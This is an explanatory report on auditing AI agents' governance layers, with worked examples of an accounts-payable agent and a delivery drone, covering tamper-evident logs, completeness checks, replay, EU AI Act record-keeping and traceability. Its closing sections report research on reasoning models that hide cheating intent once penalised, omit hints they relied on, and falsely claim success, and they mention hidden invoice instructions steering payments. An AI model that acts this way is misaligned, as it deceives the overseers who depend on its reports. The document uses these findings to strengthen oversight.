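| Facts and their sources | On approved list: yes (supplier list, version 212). Matching invoice: no (invoice system). Standing contract: yes (contract register, lease 88). Paid to this supplier in past 30 days: €0 (payment records) |
| Rule version | Rule set 14, hash 3b91…c4; rule engine 2.6 |
| Matched rules | 2 (refer) and 4 (permit) |
| Decision | Refer |
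| Human approval | Finance director, through the approval system, 10:31:47: €1,050.00 to account ending 4417 |
| Execution | Bank reference 7Q2-0931, 10:31:52: €1,050.00 to account ending 4417 |

The amount and the account appear three times, so a reader can check that the director approved what the agent proposed and that the bank paid what the director approved. Some logs leave these details out. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a draft internet standard for agent identity requires seven audit fields. These include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient. A log could meet that minimum by recording "make payment" without an amount or a recipient.

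The source of the approval matters too. Zhao's worked example is a firm that claims a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of an approval. The confirmation shows only that the agent's interface recorded a click under somebody's account. The firm should therefore take its approval records from a system that the agent cannot write to.

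The layer cannot write the whole record at once, because the director approves the rent more than an hour after the request. The layer should add the approval and the bank's confirmation as new entries with the same request number. If it filled in the first entry later, an auditor could not distinguish the change from tampering.

A drone's record has the same structure. Its facts include the altimeter reading and the measured rate of climb, and the fallback command takes the place of the human approval.

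### Whether anyone has changed the entries

Storing a hash next to each record gives little protection, because someone who changes a record can also recompute its hash. Someone who deletes both leaves no trace. A hash chain makes this harder by including the previous hash in each new one:

h_i = SHA256(h_(i−1) || R_i)

Here R_i is the i-th record, the two bars mean joining one piece of data to the next, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0. Each hash depends on every record before it, because h_(i−1) was computed from h_(i−2), and so on back to the start.

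A toy version makes the effect visible. Replace SHA-256 with the remainder after dividing (7 × previous hash + amount) by 101, and start from zero. The first payment, €800, leaves 93. The second gives 7 × 93 + 1,050 = 1,701, which leaves 85. Now suppose that somebody changes the second payment to €950, to make it look as though it was below the €1,000 limit:

| Record | Original amount | Original hash | Hash after the change |
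|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €800 | 93 | 93 |
| 2 | €1,050 | 85 | 86 |
| 3 | €400 | 86 | 93 |
| 4 | €620 | 10 | 59 |

If the forger changes only the amount, the auditor recomputes the second hash and gets 86 instead of the stored 85. If the forger corrects that hash as well, the third one no longer fits. To hide the change, the forger has to replace every hash from the second record onwards. (The toy function has a flaw, since changing the amount to €949 would leave the hash at 85. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, and nobody has published two inputs that produce the same one.)

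Someone who controls the whole store can forge the chain by recomputing its hashes. An ordinary laptop can do this for a million short records in a few seconds, and the forged chain is consistent. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, whose VeriWeave layer uses this formula, acknowledge that a chain alone cannot stop such an attacker. The chain reveals tampering only if someone protects the latest hash outside the store or authenticates it with a key. In the toy example, an outside accountant who had written down the final hash, 10, would notice that the forged chain ends in 59.

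A stored hash of this kind is a checkpoint. Auditors can also use checkpoints to detect a simpler trick, deleting the most recent records, which leaves a shorter chain that passes every internal check.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents from a separate machine, supplies the latest hash on request so that operators can keep it in immutable storage. It also numbers the entries, and its checking tool distinguishes a gap in the numbering from an altered entry.

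A forger can still rewrite any entry logged after the last checkpoint, so a company that makes one each night leaves up to a day's payment records open to tampering. The auditor should get the checkpoints directly from whoever holds them and find out whether any of the log's administrators could have changed them.

### Merkle trees and signed receipts

To check one record in a chain against a checkpoint, an auditor needs every record between the two. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single root hash remains. With eight records, an auditor can confirm that the third is in the tree using three other hashes: the fourth record's, the one that covers the first two records, and the one that covers the last four. The auditor combines these with the third record's hash and compares the result with the root.

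Doubling the log adds only one hash to this proof. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the method to agents, cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed a 3 KB proof. A similar proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged, with new records added at the end. The root must still be kept safe outside the store, since whoever controls all the records can build a new tree.

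AgentBound, a system by Kaul and colleagues, protects each decision separately by issuing a receipt that contains the action, the versions of the rules, the individual judgements and the outcome. The agent's software signs the receipt, and the governance layer then signs all of it, including the agent's signature. Neither can change the receipt afterwards without invalidating a signature. An outsider with the public keys and the recorded versions of the rules can check the signatures and repeat the decision.

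The two signatures add little if the same administrator holds both keys. Deleting a receipt leaves the others valid, so Kaul and colleagues assume that receipts are stored in an append-only ledger. AgentBound issues the receipt when it reaches a decision, before the action takes place, so the receipt cannot confirm that a payment went through. Kaul and colleagues have not yet published experimental results.

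A hash chain with outside checkpoints is probably enough for the accounts agent. A Merkle tree becomes worthwhile when outsiders need to verify individual payments without seeing the rest. Double signatures become worthwhile when the agent and the layer belong to different organisations.

### Finding actions that have no entry

All of these methods protect only entries already in the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it cannot guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. *Mandato* (2026), which describes a chained log with timestamped checkpoints, claims that an auditor can use the checkpoints to verify completeness. This can be true only in the sense that no entry has disappeared since a checkpoint.

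Zhao proves that a log cannot establish its own completeness. An agent that made only the payments in its June log would have left the same log if it had also made a forbidden payment that nobody recorded. A check that reads only the log has to give the same answer in both cases, so it can never safely conclude that all payments followed the rules. Signing the entries does not help, because the signatures are valid in both cases.

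Zhao also reports an experiment from a recent preprint in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28. The sample is small, but the hash chain's failure to detect omissions is consistent with the proof.

The auditor therefore needs a second record from a source that the agent and its operators do not control. For payments, this can be the bank's own list. Suppose the bank lists 10,000 payments by the agent in June, and the log has 9,988 entries for completed payments. It looks as though twelve entries are missing. But when the auditor matches the two lists by reference number, amount and account, the result is:

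| Where the payment appears | Number |
|---|---|
| Both lists | 9,979 |
| Bank's list only | 21 |
| Decision log only | 9 |

Twenty-one payments have no entry, and nine entries have no payment. The totals differ by only 12 because the two kinds of error partly cancel. The auditor would have to match the lists even if each contained exactly 10,000 items.

The causes might be as follows. Fifteen of the 21 payments took place during four minutes when the log's disk was full. Four went out just after midnight on 1 June, and their entries are in the log for May. The other two came from the agent's machine through the bank's website. Of the nine surplus entries, six belong to payments that the bank rejected because the account had closed, and three are duplicates from retries.

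The two website payments are the most serious finding because they bypassed the rule engine. An auditor who reported only that the log covered 99.88% of payments would have hidden them.

The engine may have decided all 15 payments from the interruption correctly, but nobody can now show it. Zhao recommends calling such cases undecidable, naming the record that would have settled them, and reporting the lost records as a separate failure. One proven violation refutes the claim that every payment in June followed the rules, but to support the claim, the auditor has to match every payment and find that each one complied.

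The auditor also needs to know who made a payment that has no matching log entry. In Zhao's example, a mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account and the log shows three, but people also use that account, so one of them could have sent the unlogged email. Giving the agent its own bank login would prevent this ambiguity for payments.

The drone's motor controller can provide the second record if it numbers and stores every command it receives. At ten commands a second, 10,000 commands take less than 17 minutes. Twelve missing entries in a row would cover 1.2 seconds, long enough for a drone climbing at 5 m/s to rise 6 m, which is more than half of its 10 m safety margin.

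A second record may cover only some of the routes the agent could use to make payments. The bank's list will not include purchases on a company credit card, so the auditor needs a statement for every account the agent might reach. Blocked payments never reach the bank, so to check those entries the auditor can compare the log with network records of the requests that reached the rule engine. If the log left out blocked requests, nobody would notice how often the agent attempts forbidden payments.

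### Whether an action may proceed when logging fails

The fifteen unlogged payments went ahead because the engine kept running while its log was full. Some designers choose this behaviour. In RiskGate, Marín and Chaudhary wrap the logging code so that "logging failures never affect governance decisions". The advantages are that a full disk does not stop the service and a bug in the logging code cannot interfere with a decision to block.

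The drawback is that the layer may permit an action without recording it. Anyone who can fill the disk can then stop the logging while the agent keeps working.

For payments, it is better to log the decision before acting on it. The engine stores its decision, waits until the storage system confirms the entry, releases the payment, and then adds the bank's confirmation. If the first write fails, the engine holds the payment. If the system crashes halfway through, the log contains an entry without a bank confirmation, and the auditor knows which payment to look up at the bank. An occasional late payment seems a minor drawback.

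A drone cannot hover indefinitely while logging is down, and its fallback must never depend on the log. The governance layer can still make permission to continue the delivery depend on logging. If logging does not resume within a short time, the layer ends the delivery and lands the drone. Local memory can store records during the interruption. At ten 1 KB records a second, an hour's flight takes 36 MB, so lack of space is not a good reason to lose records.

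To test how the governance layer behaves when it cannot write to its log, the auditor can fill the log's disk on a test system, then send one request that the rules permit and one that they forbid. The forbidden request should fail whatever the state of the log. The layer should handle the permitted request as the company has told its reviewers it would.

### Replaying old decisions

In a replay, the auditor runs a logged request through the recorded version of the rules and compares the result with the recorded decision. If the company raises its limit to €1,500 in July, the June rent should still come out as "refer", because the replay uses the old rules. VeriWeave attaches a hash of the rule set to each decision for this purpose. According to Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, a replay should reproduce the original result if the request, the rules, the treatment of evidence, the thresholds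 and the evaluation time are all the same.

Several things can make the results differ even if nobody has tampered with anything:

- If the engine reads the current time, a rule about the past 30 days or a document's expiry date may give a new answer. The replay has to use the recorded time.
- If the engine looks up facts again, they may have changed. Suppose the landlord leaves the approved list in August. An engine that consults the current list will then block the June rent, so the log needs the original answer or the version of the list.
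- If a threshold adapts during operation, as RiskGate's does, the log needs the value that applied at the moment of the decision.
- If a language model supplies a score or a judgement, it may produce a different one on the second run.

The hardest problem to fix is that rerunning a model may not reproduce its score. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a model can reach different compliance decisions on the same question because it samples its output at random. The provider may also withdraw the model. The company can log the score and use it to replay the decision, which checks how the rules used the score but not whether the score was reasonable.

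Bandara and colleagues want agents to apply the rules in their own reasoning before they act, and they treat the written reasoning as the log. They argue that this makes compliance more consistent and easier to explain. The log is weak audit evidence because the component being audited writes the justification for its own actions, and nobody can reliably reproduce that justification.

A successful replay can also repeat a mistake. If the engine rounds €1,040 down to €1,000 before it checks the limit, it will do the same in the replay, and the two decisions will agree. The auditor should therefore decide some of the cases by hand from the written rules. The company's rules are short enough that a programmer who has not seen the engine could write a second one from them in a day or so and run all 10,000 payments through it.

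### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations where the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to monitoring it after it reaches the market, and to monitoring its operation.

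The article's third paragraph also sets minimum contents for logs, such as the start and end of each use, but only for remote biometric identification systems. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, unfinished company guidance, lists these minimum requirements without that restriction, so such summaries are worth checking against the law.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 gives companies more time to comply. According to the National Law Review, it moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, which are listed in Annex III of the Act and include those used in employment or credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives a deadline of 2 August 2028. Modulos, a compliance software company, adds that systems on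 the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The accounts agent probably falls outside Article 12, because paying invoices is not one of the listed high-risk uses. For a system the article does cover, compliance is a minimal standard for an auditor because, as Zhao observes, the article requires recording but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* takes a stricter view of the law and argues that technical logs are insufficient where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures arise in delegation and oversight. In the rent example, a fuller record might include what the approval screen displayed and how long the director looked at it.

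The technical standards that are supposed to fill in the detail are late, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives their delay as one reason for the amendment. The international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, defines common requirements and an information model for log events. Zhao found it at the final-draft stage, which it had entered in the spring. Its project record had been at stage 50.20, when national standards bodies vote on the final text, since 28 August 2026.

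A European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to support the Act directly. According to VDE, a German engineering association, it covers how to choose the events to log and refers to the ISO/IEC standard. In late September 2026 it was still "under approval". An older listing, iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, gives 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European edition of the ISO/IEC standard. If that edition is published then, companies with stand-alone systems will have less than six months to apply it.

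### Retention, privacy and outside access

Article 19 of the Act (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months, unless other law provides otherwise. BAUER GROUP's guidance gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Six months is short for financial records. If accountants examine the company's 2026 payments in March 2027, the record of the June rent could have been deleted in December.

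The company must also keep everything needed to interpret the log: old rule sets and supplier lists, the engine's software, and the keys for checking signatures. Without rule set 14, the rent entry shows what the engine decided, but nobody can replay the decision.

Invoices and emails contain personal data, so keeping everything forever would conflict with privacy law, but deleting an entry breaks a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* solves this by storing the data in separate encrypted fields and computing its hashes over short digests of the data. When the retention period ends, the software clears those fields but keeps the entries, so the chain still verifies.

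*Mandato* stores commitments to sensitive values, which are hashes that the company can later match to the original values if an investigator needs them. An ordinary hash would be unsafe for a value that is easy to guess. A computer can hash all 100,000 possible amounts from one cent to €1,000 in less than a second and look for a match, so the software should combine each value with a secret random number before hashing it.

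After erasure, the auditor can still verify that a decision took place and what it was, but can no longer replay it if the facts were erased. A sensible compromise is to erase the invoice image and emails early and keep the amount, the yes-or-no facts and the rule version longer.

An outside investigator should not have to rely on the company's own export of the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* lets third parties check the log's integrity without trusting the operator, and it can disclose the contents of one event while keeping the others encrypted. To check that the log is complete, the investigator should get the payment list directly from the bank. Zhao suggests that buyers ask a vendor, before signing a contract, who writes each record and whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain it.

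The company can rehearse this before an incident. It gives an outsider a request number and the access a real investigator would have, and asks them to decide on that payment using the written rules. If the outsider has to call the engineers to find out what a field means, the record is incomplete.

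## Tracing each decision to a rule, a requirement and a hazard

The log entry for the June rent shows that rule 2 referred the payment to the finance director, but not why the company has that rule or whether anyone tested it. To answer those questions, the auditor needs traceability, which means two-way links from a hazard through the requirement, rule, code, test and logged decision to the outcome.

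### Links in both directions

The idea comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with working out and recording what a system must do. In their 1994 paper "An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem", Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein gave the usual definition of traceability as the ability to follow the life of a requirement forwards and backwards, from its origin through development to use and later revision. They also urged engineers to pay more attention to the stage before a requirement enters the specification. In a governance layer, that stage includes the link to the hazard. Without that link, an auditor can show that the drone obeys a 120 m limit but not what the limit is for.

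Auditors can follow the links forwards to check whether the layer deals with every hazard, and backwards to check whether everything in the layer has a reason to be there. NASA's software engineering requirement *SWE-052* calls for links in both directions for the agency's three highest classes of software. These links connect software requirements to higher-level requirements, hazards, design, verification and non-conformances (recorded failures to meet a requirement), and the design to the code. The link to non-conformances is easy to forget because it matters mostly after the system enters service. If the drone reaches 121 m, the record of that flight should link to the 120 m requirement.

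DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, makes similar demands. According to *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), the standard lets developers organise their work in many ways but requires them to maintain links in both directions between requirements at all levels, source code and test data.

### Why a learned policy breaks the chain

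Programmers of ordinary flight software can record which lines of code implement each requirement, but in a trained network no identifiable group of parameters implements a requirement such as "stay below 120 m". *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* concludes that a machine-learning model cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives. It instead classifies the trained model as a low-level requirement, which works at level D because the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply there. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) classifies its model the same way at the more demanding level C, and tests the network to show that it complies with the high-level requirements. Such tests can show that the network recognises signs, but not which part of the network does so.

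In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write that a trained model responds consistently to similar inputs, but its logic comes from correlations in data and people cannot interpret its weights. This explains the difficulty of tracing decisions more convincingly than *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which blames non-deterministic behaviour and quotes a European report that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". Even if a network repeated its outputs perfectly, an auditor could not trace a decision to a line of code. The usual check that tests have exercised all the code doesn't help either, because a single test can exercise every neuron.

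*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) proposes other kinds of traceability link for neural networks, including a way to trace the trial and error of developing them. European aviation guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, asks developers to document how each version of a model was produced, from the raw data to the deployed network. If the drone's policy mistakes a power line for a shadow, those records may lead an engineer to badly labelled images, but they don't connect the 120 m limit to any part of the network.

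Explicit rules make decisions traceable again, but only in the governance layer. Somebody wrote the ceiling rule for a reason, and a programmer can point to the code that applies it. The rules don't help trace a requirement that depends on the policy, such as finding an efficient route to the customer.

### A trace matrix for the drone

Engineers usually record the links in a trace matrix, which for a small project can be a spreadsheet. Reading a row from left to right follows a hazard forwards, and reading it from right to left follows a test back to its reason. Part of the drone's matrix might look like this:

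| Hazard | Requirement | Rule | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: collision with a light aircraft | R1: stay below 120 m | L1: level off and descend when the altimeter reads 110 m | Ceiling module | T1: climb at full speed |
| H1 | R2: detect a faulty altimeter | L2: land if the two height sensors differ by more than 5 m | Sensor module | None |
| H2: drone lands on people | R3: stay away from crowded parks | None | None | None |
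| H3: wind carries the drone away | R4: do not take off in strong wind | L3: refuse take-off if the wind exceeds 10 m/s | Launch module | T2: simulated wind of 9 and 11 m/s |
| None | None | L4: limit descents to 2 m/s | Motor module | T3: command a descent at 4 m/s |

Three rows have gaps, and each gap calls for a different response.

R3 is a requirement without a rule. An older NASA text in *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* calls a requirement with no child "widowed". Perhaps the operator's manual has an instruction for staff to plan routes around parks. That may be an acceptable precaution, but the company then cannot claim that the layer controls the hazard, because a person does. Either the engineers build the rule or the company names the person responsible and checks that person's work.

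L4 is an orphan, a rule without a requirement. NASA advises the team to discuss whether an orphan is necessary and, if it is, to add the missing source. An experienced pilot might explain that a drone descending too fast can sink into its own downwash and lose lift. In that case the rule is sound and the list of hazards was incomplete. If nobody can justify L4, it may be left over from an older model. It could even be dangerous, because it limits how fast the drone can descend to avoid another aircraft. The engineers should find out which explanation is right before they delete L4.

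Rule L2 has no test, so nobody has shown that it works. NASA's *SWE-192* requires projects to test every software requirement that traces to a hazardous event, its cause or its mitigation. A test of L2 might reveal that one sensor reports feet and the other metres. NASA lists the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, where subsystems used different units, as a failure of requirements verification and traceability.

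A filled cell can also mislead. T1 is listed beside L1, but if T1 climbs too slowly, it might never trigger the rule. The auditor can check whether it does by running T1 again with L1 switched off, as with the substitution test.

### One intervention backwards

Suppose the log for last Tuesday contains a blocked climb. The policy proposed climbing at 4 m/s, the altimeter read 110.2 m, rule L1 in rule set 9 matched, and the drone levelled off and descended. An auditor can follow this record back to its hazard in five steps:

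1. **Check the outcome.** With a delay of 0.4 s and a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², the drone should have climbed another 4 × 0.4 + 4²/(2 × 2.5) = 4.8 m. The altimeter should therefore have peaked at about 115.0 m, and the log shows 114.9 m.
2. **Find the rule.** The archive contains rule set 9, with a trigger of 110 m in L1, and the company's records show that it was in force last Tuesday.
3. **Find the code.** The hash in the record matches the build that contains the ceiling module.
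4. **Find the test.** T1 passed on that build. If it last passed on an earlier build, the link is broken even though the matrix has no empty cell.
5. **Find the reason.** L1 implements R1, which exists because of H1, the risk of colliding with a light aircraft.

If any step requires a phone call to an engineer who happens to remember, the auditor should record a missing link.

### One hazard forwards

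The matrix links H1 to requirements R1 and R2, and these to rules L1 and L2. The auditor then has to find every decision that concerned those rules. If the operator made 500 flights of 20 minutes last month, with ten decisions a second, the log holds six million decisions, and L1 might have intervened in 42 of them.

Those 42 are the obvious ones to read, but a false allow would be among the actions the layer permitted. The auditor should also retrieve every permitted climb above, say, 105 m, every disagreement between the two height sensors, and every flight that an independent tracker recorded above 110 m without an intervention. This search is possible only if the log stores the facts for permitted actions as well as blocked ones. Finally, the auditor looks for outcomes missing from the log, for example in reports from pilots who saw the drone too close.

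The forward trace for H2 ends at requirement R3, which has no rule, so no logged decision traces back to it. An auditor who worked only from the log would not learn that the company had identified the hazard.

### How many records to check

A program can check all six million records to confirm that each one names a rule that exists in the stated version, and that the rule is linked to a requirement and a test. A person has to judge whether the requirement addresses the hazard and whether the facts in the record justified applying the rule, but there are too many records for people to read them all.

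The zero-failure bound determines the sample size. If the auditor draws 300 records at random and finds no broken link, the rate of broken links is below about 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 records, again with no broken link. At five minutes per record, the first sample takes 25 hours to check and the second takes 250. The auditor must draw from the whole log, because 300 consecutive records from the drone cover only 30 seconds of one flight.

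If one of the 300 records has a broken link, the upper limit on the rate of broken links rises to about 4.7/300, or 1.6%. It would be wrong to fix that record, draw another 300 and report only the clean sample. When the true rate is 1%, about one sample in twenty has no broken links by chance, so an auditor who keeps drawing will eventually get a clean sample.

A random sample is also poor at finding rare, severe decisions. Suppose 20 of the accounts agent's 10,000 payments in June were above €20,000. The chance that a sample of 300 contains none of them is about 0.97²⁰, or 54%. Even if the approval was missing for all 20, the overall rate of broken links could be as low as 0.2%, so the auditor could truthfully report a rate below 1% while missing the most expensive failures of the month.

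Severe decisions therefore need their own sample. If there are only 20 large payments or 42 blocked climbs, the auditor should check them all. For a group of several thousand, the auditor can sample 300 and report the result separately. Severity depends on possible harm, so the severe group should include changes to a supplier's bank details, even though no money moves at the time. The auditor should define the groups before looking at any results, and take payment amounts from the bank's records.

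Obtaining a project's documents can take longer than reading them. NASA records a case in which it took about six months to get limited access, which still did not allow analysis with software tools. NASA advises specifying in the contract whether reviewers may only view the documents or will receive the files.

### ClinGuard's decision records

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a governance layer for software agents that arrange hospital referrals and discharges. Its records contain many of the links an auditor needs. Every claim an agent makes must point to a source, with a timestamp, a measure of uncertainty and any conflicting evidence. The record also lists each policy the layer applied, with its version and result, and the log entry identifies the exact build of the checking software.

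In the worked example, the agent proposes sending a patient's referral packet to a nursing facility. The plan fails version 2.1 of one policy because the packet lacks a screening form that the hospital's written procedure requires. It passes a second policy, on checking the patient's medications. The layer returns the plan for revision and drafts a task to obtain the form. A reader can trace this decision to the policy and then to the hospital's procedure. The published format has no field for a hazard, so the hospital would have to document the link from procedure to hazard elsewhere.

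Wu and colleagues have built the records and tested them on synthetic patients and past hospital data, but not in live care. They introduced five kinds of fault into each of 300 proposals. The most relevant fault here is a citation of a nonexistent policy, which looks like a valid link. The layer detected it in 99% of the synthetic cases and in all 100 cases from hospital data. The language model also produced malformed policy identifiers in two of the unaltered proposals, so false links can appear without an attacker.

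For all five faults together, the detection rates were 91.1% and 87.4%. Most of the undetected faults were missing prerequisites. Neither data set included the screening form, so the prerequisite check had already failed on the unaltered proposals, and the added fault often could not count as a new detection.

These results support only the claim that the software can produce such records and notice certain broken links. Wu and colleagues derived the faults from the layer's own checks, so the layer may miss other kinds more often. No proposal in the performance tests was approved, so there is no evidence about the records of permitted actions, where a wrongly allowed action would appear. Wu and colleagues also do not report asking an outside auditor to reconstruct a decision. Three of the five authors are inventors on a pending patent for the method, which is another reason for an independent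 trial.

### Why the policy proposed the action

A complete trace explains why the layer permitted an action, but not why the policy proposed it. Suppose the accounts agent pays one supplier's €800 invoice on the day it arrives and leaves another supplier's €800 invoice for three weeks. Both payments have complete traces, since each supplier is on the list, each invoice matches an order and each amount is below the limit. But the rules restrict which payments the agent may make, not their order, so the traces don't show why the first supplier was paid sooner. It may offer a discount for early payment, or its invoice may contain a hidden instruction to pay it first.

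ClinGuard's records also list the options the system considered and rejected. In the nursing-home example, one facility was outside the insurer's network and nobody had verified what another could provide. An auditor can check whether those statements were true. But if the agent supplied them, they might be true and still not be the reasons for its choice.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and there is a good case for logging it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only the model's actions. If the accounts agent wrote that an invoice contained an instruction to pay immediately, the auditor would have a lead that no payment rule could provide.

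A model's written reasoning may not report the real cause of its decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. Among cases where the model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Companies have since replaced both models, so these percentages may be out of date. The 2026 results from Li and colleagues offer little reassurance, because their agents often claimed success that the checks did not confirm.

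Training can make the problem worse. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and continued to cheat. A company that grades its agent on how acceptable its explanations sound could end up with acceptable explanations without any change in the agent's behaviour.

The agent's explanation is still worth keeping in a separate field, labeled as the agent's unverified account and not used as input to any rule. An auditor should investigate if the agent admits to something improper in its explanation, but should not clear a payment because the explanation sounds innocent.

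The auditor can also test an explanation by experiment. If the agent writes that it paid the first supplier early to get a discount, the auditor removes the discount from a test copy of the invoice and reruns the agent several times, because its output varies. If the agent still pays that supplier first just as often, the discount was probably not the reason. If deleting one odd sentence from the invoice changes the payment order, the auditor has found a likely cause without examining the agent's parameters. The company could then add a rule that orders payments by due date, and later traces would cover that choice too.

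## Measuring whether autonomy stays within its bounds

A trace can show that blocking one climb followed the rules. But a claim that the drone stays within its bounds covers every flight, so the auditor has to count how often the drone exceeds them. Evidence could disprove a claim such as "The drone rises above 120 m less than once per million flight hours" because it specifies an event to count. "The drone operates safely" is too vague to test this way.

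### Choosing the denominators

Suppose the accounts agent proposes 10,000 payments in July, and an accountant later works out what the rule engine should have done with each one:

| Correct decision | Engine permitted | Engine referred | Engine blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 9,215 | 485 | 0 | 9,700 |
| Refer | 4 | 196 | 0 | 200 |
| Block | 2 | 3 | 95 | 100 |

The usual measures are fractions of these numbers, with different denominators:

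| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-allow rate | 6 wrongly permitted | 300 that the engine should have referred or blocked | 2% |
| False-review rate | 485 needlessly referred | 9,700 that it could safely have permitted | 5% |
| Referral recall | 196 correctly referred | 200 that needed a person | 98% |
| Referral precision | 196 correctly referred | 684 referred | 29% |
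| Intervention rate | 779 referred or blocked | 10,000 proposed | 7.8% |

The same engine can look much better when its errors are divided by a different total. Dividing the six false allows by all 10,000 payments gives a rate of 0.06%. That rate would halve if the agent proposed another 10,000 harmless payments, although the engine would be no better at stopping bad ones. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues divide both false allows and false reviews by all cases in their VeriWeave experiments, so readers have to convert these rates before comparing them with other studies.

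Precision depends on the mix of cases even when the denominator is right. Only 29% of the July payments sent to a person needed human review. Across all July payments, 2% needed it, compared with 13% of the cases in VeriWeave's 150 labelled scenarios. An engine with the same error rates would have a precision of about 78% on VeriWeave's mix. A company that estimated its review workload from such a test would hire too few reviewers.

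The auditor has to choose whether to measure the drone's breach rate per hour or per action. A per-action limit can sound stricter than it is. At ten decisions a second, "fewer than one breach per million actions" permits a breach about every 28 hours. The auditor also has to define one breach. A drone that spends three seconds above 120 m makes 30 decisions there, but most people would call that one breach. If it dips to 119.9 m halfway through, a program that counts every climb past 120 m will wrongly count two.

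Once there is a deadline for getting from detection to a safe state, the measure is the share of interventions that meet it. At its full climb speed of 5 m/s, the drone should stop climbing within 2.4 s, which allows 0.4 s for the layer to react and 2 s to slow down. The denominator has to include interventions that never reached a safe state. If 41 of last month's 42 interventions took two seconds and the fallback failed to start in the other, the average recorded time would still be two seconds, because the failed intervention has no time to record.

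The auditor should also define when each time limit starts and ends. The California Department of Motor Vehicles press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a rule requiring manufacturers to direct their vehicles to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of receiving a message. Under that wording, the two minutes could end when the manufacturer sends the instruction or when the last vehicle leaves.

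### What each kind of evidence covers

A proof covers every case in its model, including those nobody would think to test, but nothing outside it. The other kinds of evidence are weaker, though they can reveal what the model leaves out.

In a systematic search, software looks for a breach by repeatedly simulating flights. It records how close the drone came to 120 m, slightly changes the wind, the load or the policy's proposals, and keeps the changes that bring the drone closer. After a few thousand rounds, it may find a gust that arrives just as the fallback starts and carries the drone to 120.3 m. One such flight shows that the claim is false in the simulator, and engineers can investigate whether it could happen in a real flight. A search that finds no breach does not give a failure rate, because the zero-failure bound requires a sample of flights as they occur in service and the search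 deliberately picks unusual ones.

Fault injection means breaking something on purpose. To test the drone's rule L2, which lands it if its two height sensors disagree, engineers could feed the layer a false altimeter reading at 300 random moments in simulated flights. If the drone reaches a safe state every time, L2 fails on fewer than about 1% of such faults. Suppose the manufacturer's records show that the altimeter develops a fault at most once in 10,000 hours. The rate of breaches from this cause is then below

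10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per hour,

or one per million hours, and the engineers needed only 300 tests to show it. If the two limits each have 95% confidence, the result has at least 90%. It also covers only breaches that start with an altimeter fault, and only if the injected faults resemble real ones. Freezing the reading at the same value 300 times would be closer to one test than to 300.

In shadow mode, the company sees the layer's decisions on real proposals before anything depends on them. Payments the layer would have blocked still go ahead, so the company can eventually learn from fraud reports or satisfied suppliers whether those decisions were right. This is hard to learn once the layer starts blocking payments. But the agent never receives a refusal in shadow mode, so the company learns nothing about what the agent does after one.

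Data from the working system includes the effects of weather, suppliers and mistakes that nobody thought to simulate. It is the most realistic evidence, but also the slowest to collect when breaches are rare.

### How much a clean record shows

None of the three rule engines in Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' comparison permitted any of the 70 scenarios that people would have reviewed or denied. An engine that wrongly permits 4.2% of such cases, or one in 24, would still have about a 5% chance of permitting none of the 70, since (1 − 0.042)⁷⁰ ≈ 0.05. Using all 150 scenarios in this calculation would wrongly lower the 4.2% to 2.0%, because only these 70 could be wrongly permitted.

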